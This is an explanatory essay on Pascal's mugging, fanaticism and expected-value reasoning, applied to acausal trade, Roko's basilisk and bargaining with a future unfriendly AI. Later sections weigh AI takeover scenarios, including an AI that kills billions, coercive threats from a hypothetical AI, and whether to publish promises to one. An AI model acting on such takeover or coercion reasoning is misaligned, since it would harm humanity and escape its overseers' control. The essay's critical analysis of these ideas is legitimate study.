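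People may also find a new combination of theories credible because they find its parts credible. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, people who bring up the basilisk on other websites don't seem very interested in Roko's specific claims and tend to end up discussing older ideas he cited, such as timeless decision theory. But someone could accept timeless decision theory and still reject the basilisk, as Yudkowsky did.

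Many-worlds and logical decision theory fit together well. If many-worlds is true, there are enormous numbers of near-copies whose decisions might be correlated, which makes correlated choice more important. But this fit doesn't make many-worlds more likely, since physicists would see the same experimental results whichever decision theory was correct. It also doesn't answer the causal theorist, who can accept that the copies exist and still deny that her choice affects them.

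Independent checks are more informative because they can contradict a theory. For example, Strasberg and colleagues ran their simulations without assuming that Hanson was right. The results supported one part of his proposal but not the size cutoff.

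## Whether a remote possibility should change present decisions

An improbable proposal may still deserve attention if enough depends on it. The usual way to judge this is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 10 lives, so by this measure it is better than saving five people for certain. The same rule can let a very doubtful claim outweigh everything else, and every known way of preventing that has serious drawbacks.

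### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. The number takes only a few symbols to express, but it has more digits than there are atoms in the known universe. The stranger can make it vastly larger by adding one more symbol, which hardly complicates his story. If the probability of a story depends on how simple it is, the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

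In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer and used simpler numbers. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises him 10¹⁸ happy days in exchange for it, and Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will keep his word is one in 10¹⁶. The expected gain is 100 happy days, or 99 after subtracting the wallet, so Pascal hands it over.

A few philosophers think choices like this can be right. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Wilkinson admits it feels wrong to choose the research, but doesn't trust the feeling, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, they wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a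 catastrophic loss. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, notes that fanaticism applies to disasters too, so that a tiny chance of a sufficiently extreme disaster is worse than any ordinary bad outcome.

The best argument for fanaticism is that it follows from a series of reasonable steps. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers her ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then a hundred years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living any longer. To avoid this result, she must either refuse some trade no matter how much the devil adds to the prize, or deny that a series of improvements leaves her better off overall.

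### Ways to keep the wallet

One response is to put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. If no reward is worth more than a million happy days to Pascal, the mugger's offer is worth at most a ten-billionth of a happy day. But close to the limit, even huge improvements add almost no value, and Beckstead and Thomas point out that events in remote galaxies could bring the universe's value close to it. Suppose the value of a universe with n good lives is n/(n + 10¹⁰), which never reaches 1. Adding a billion good lives to an empty universe raises its value by 0.09. If distant galaxies already contain 10²⁰ good lives, adding the same billion here raises it by only 10⁻²¹. It seems absurd that helping people on Earth could matter so much less because of galaxies nobody can reach. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that such limits can also favour a choice that is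 better for no one and worse for some people, if the value of an outcome depends on the sum of everyone's welfare.

Another response is to ignore outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold, such as one in a trillion. But a likely outcome can always be divided into unlikely ones. A 50% chance of ten happy years covers countless slightly different ways those years could go, each with a probability below the threshold, so someone who ignored them all would see no value in that chance. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of the whole range of outcomes, but they find that this still makes people implausibly timid. Kosonen adds that people who ignore small probabilities may be open to a "money pump", a sequence of choices that leaves them with a certain loss. Small risks also add up across a population. If ten billion people each ignored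 an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, we should expect about ten catastrophes.

Hanson suggested a third response in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Very few people can decide the fate of vast numbers of others, so a claim to that power deserves extra doubt. If a claim to affect N people starts with a probability of at most 1/N, its expected effect can't exceed one person, however large N is. But this penalty also applies to true claims. Someone who really could affect 10³⁰ future lives would need the equivalent of ten independent observations, each a thousand times likelier if the claim were true, to reach even odds. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), by the philosopher Dylan Balfour, makes the problem harder to dismiss because its mugger claims no magic and appeals only to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday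 action will affect it.

The last response is that opposite possibilities cancel out. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause immense suffering if our world is a badly programmed simulation, but so might not typing it. Hiller and Hasan (2023) develop this idea in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, arguing that some other stranger might reward Pascal just as lavishly for keeping his wallet, and that he has no reason to consider this less likely. They also argue that the mugger's request counts against his story, because someone with unlimited powers wouldn't need a wallet.

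Cancellation has to be almost exact, as Yudkowsky had already noted. If Pascal expects 98 happy days from refusing and 100 from accepting, he still gains two days by giving up a wallet worth one day. Hiller and Hasan answer that he needs a reason to expect more from one choice than the other. They don't apply cancellation to ordinary small risks. Driving is slightly more likely to worsen the climate than to improve it, so a driver can't dismiss the harm by imagining an equal benefit.

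Cancellation works well against a threat from an AI that doesn't exist yet, because Ana knows nothing that makes one AI's demand more credible than the opposite demand from another. It is weaker against payments for sparing humanity. *Could Roko's basilisk acausally bargain with a paperclip maximizer?* argues that people are at least slightly more likely to build a friendly AI than one with any other particular goal, so rewards for sparing humans should be more common than rewards for, say, making corkscrews. A commenter replied that the argument is extremely sensitive to the relative sizes of tiny probabilities with little evidence behind them. That seems right, and an AI deciding whether to accept the deal would have the same difficulty.

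None of these responses settles the matter. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that nobody can reject fanaticism in every case without giving up one of three very plausible principles, including the principle that any outcome could be better or worse. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel treats the theory as something people can do without when it gives bad results, as they did for most of history. Most people would deal with a mugger this way, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the theory gives bad results for a particular proposal about AI.

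### Whether acausal influence is a long shot

Many arguments about acausal trade don't involve tiny probabilities. Roko put the chance of the harm he feared at about 1 in 500, and people buy insurance against less likely disasters. But he had almost no evidence for that figure.

Supporters of multiverse-wide cooperation also deny that they are relying on a remote possibility, because faint correlations with enough distant agents can add up. Oesterheld compares this to a box of a million balls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. The chance that the box contains no blue balls is less than one in 10⁴³⁴. Similarly, someone with a tiny chance of influencing each of a vast number of agents could be nearly certain of influencing many of them.

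Hanson's penalty applies less strongly here too, because it applies to people who claim a special power over others who have no such power over them, and correlated agents all stand in the same relation to one another.

But acausal influences, unlike the balls in Oesterheld's box, may not be independent, because all of them are zero if causal decision theory is correct. Someone who gives the rival theories a 10% chance should expect a 90% chance of influencing nobody and a 10% chance of influencing a great many agents, which is still an ordinary gamble. If she gave those theories only one chance in a billion, and followed them because much more would be at stake if they were true, she would be reasoning like the mugger's victim. Some supporters of the idea accept this objection and reply that nobody should be that confident in causal decision theory.

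The same distinction limits Wilkinson's argument that fanatical choices will eventually succeed if enough people make them. The argument works if each gamble can succeed or fail independently. But the research in Wilkinson's example can succeed only if the universe has the right structure, and if it doesn't, every donor in the universe fails.

Even a near-certain effect may be harmful. Multiplying the number of agents multiplies mistakes as well as benefits, and people who know little about those agents' values may not know whether an action helps them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that acausal influence exists, and that an action's value would then lie between −5 × 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵¹. The action's ordinary effects, however good, are far too small to settle whether it is worthwhile overall. This problem is just as serious for people who ignore acausal influence, because if it exists, their choices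 have it anyway.

### What anyone would do differently

Acausal arguments matter in practice only if they favour some action that people don't already have good reason to take. A commenter under Matolcsi's post on trading with unfriendly AIs thought they probably don't. He called such trades a "potential multiplier on our success" that leaves the ranking of possible worlds unchanged. Humanity has something to trade only in branches where it succeeds, so the best plan is still to make success more likely. People can work out the details afterwards, with better information and perhaps a friendly AI to help. He didn't consider the subject a high priority, and Matolcsi largely agreed.

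Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and trade adds 10% to the value of each success. Raising humanity's chance of success from 20% to 21% is then worth 0.011 instead of 0.01. Every other way of raising that chance also becomes 10% more valuable, so the ranking of these options stays the same.

This isn't quite the whole story, because a cheap trade might rescue most of the failed branches. If P is the share of branches by weight where humanity succeeds, and v is the average value of a failed branch after allowing for the chance that the trade doesn't work, the total value is

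P + (1 − P)v

As long as v is below 1, success is still better than failure, but raising P by one percentage point is now worth only 0.01(1 − v), or 0.007 if v is 0.3. Suppose delaying powerful AI for a year would raise P by one point but forgo other benefits worth 0.008, such as earlier cures for diseases. The delay would be worthwhile without the trade, when one point is worth 0.01, but not with it.

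For someone who values planets in proportion to their number, v is practically zero, since the AI keeps nearly everything. It could be much larger for someone who cares mainly about whether people alive today survive. Greenblatt therefore thought these arguments should make people with common-sense moral views somewhat less worried about an AI takeover. But the decision changes only if the options were already close, and nobody can estimate v well enough to rely on it.

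The arguments might also affect what people tell the public. Greenblatt preferred to say that a takeover would end humanity's control over its future and probably kill billions, since he doubted that it would kill everyone. The commenter thought it would be misleading to reassure people by citing simulations. He said he could use the same method to win any argument about the future. For example, he could promise to simulate many early Earths on which AI develops slowly, then say that everyone should expect slow development.

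### Possible exceptions

Publishing a promise to a future AI is one action that people would have little other reason to take. It takes little effort, and it can't wait, because the AI has to read the promise before taking over. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a takeover that would kill eight billion people, and a promise makes the AI one in a million more likely to spare them. The expected benefit of an afternoon's writing is then 800 lives. But the one in a million is invented, which makes this calculation close to Pascal's mugging. A promise could also encourage takeovers, as Matolcsi recognised. Matolcsi's offer is already public, so a second one would add less, and an AI able to predict what successful humans would do may not need to read either. It seems reasonable for people who intend to keep such a promise to publish one, but hard to justify putting in much more effort than that.

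The 2010 suggestion that an unfriendly AI is better than no AI could also affect how people divide their efforts between AI and other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. Greenblatt ranked the two the other way round, for a reason unrelated to trade. If a pandemic killed everyone, apes or other animals might eventually evolve into a new civilisation, which he would trust more than an unfriendly AI. Suppose this has a 10% chance of happening and the new civilisation would be worth half as much as ours. The expected value is then 0.05 of a good future, which is 5,000 times the value of an AI that devotes 0.00001 of its resources to human values. The prospect of trade would decide the ranking only if a new civilisation were extremely unlikely or worth very little.

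The strongest exception is the design of AI systems. People can leave the details of acausal trade until later only if the AIs they build are still able to consider them. A friendly AI that permanently follows causal decision theory would never give up resources to help branches that have already split off. One that would do so might save people in branches where humanity failed. *Could Roko's basilisk acausally bargain with a paperclip maximizer?* therefore concludes that people have an ordinary causal reason to build that kind of AI, which they can do without taking part in the bargain themselves.

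Lukas Finnveden suggested in 2023 that multiverse-wide cooperation makes it 1.5 to 10 times more valuable to work on AIs that benefit other value systems. Paul Christiano guessed that knowing what such cooperation recommends, and how to build it into AI, would be worth 5–10% as much as knowing how to align AI with human values, though he later thought some of the guesses behind that figure were too low. These estimates are personal judgements based on hardly any data. Work on these questions could take effort away from alignment.

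Much of this work is worth doing anyway, for Wei Dai's reasons and to make ordinary conflicts between AIs less dangerous. The part that depends most on acausal arguments is trying to make an AI cooperative towards distant agents even if it turns out to be unfriendly to us. The case for starting now is that developers may be unable to change such an AI later. But they would first need to know which kinds of cooperation to encourage, and researchers don't yet agree on that.
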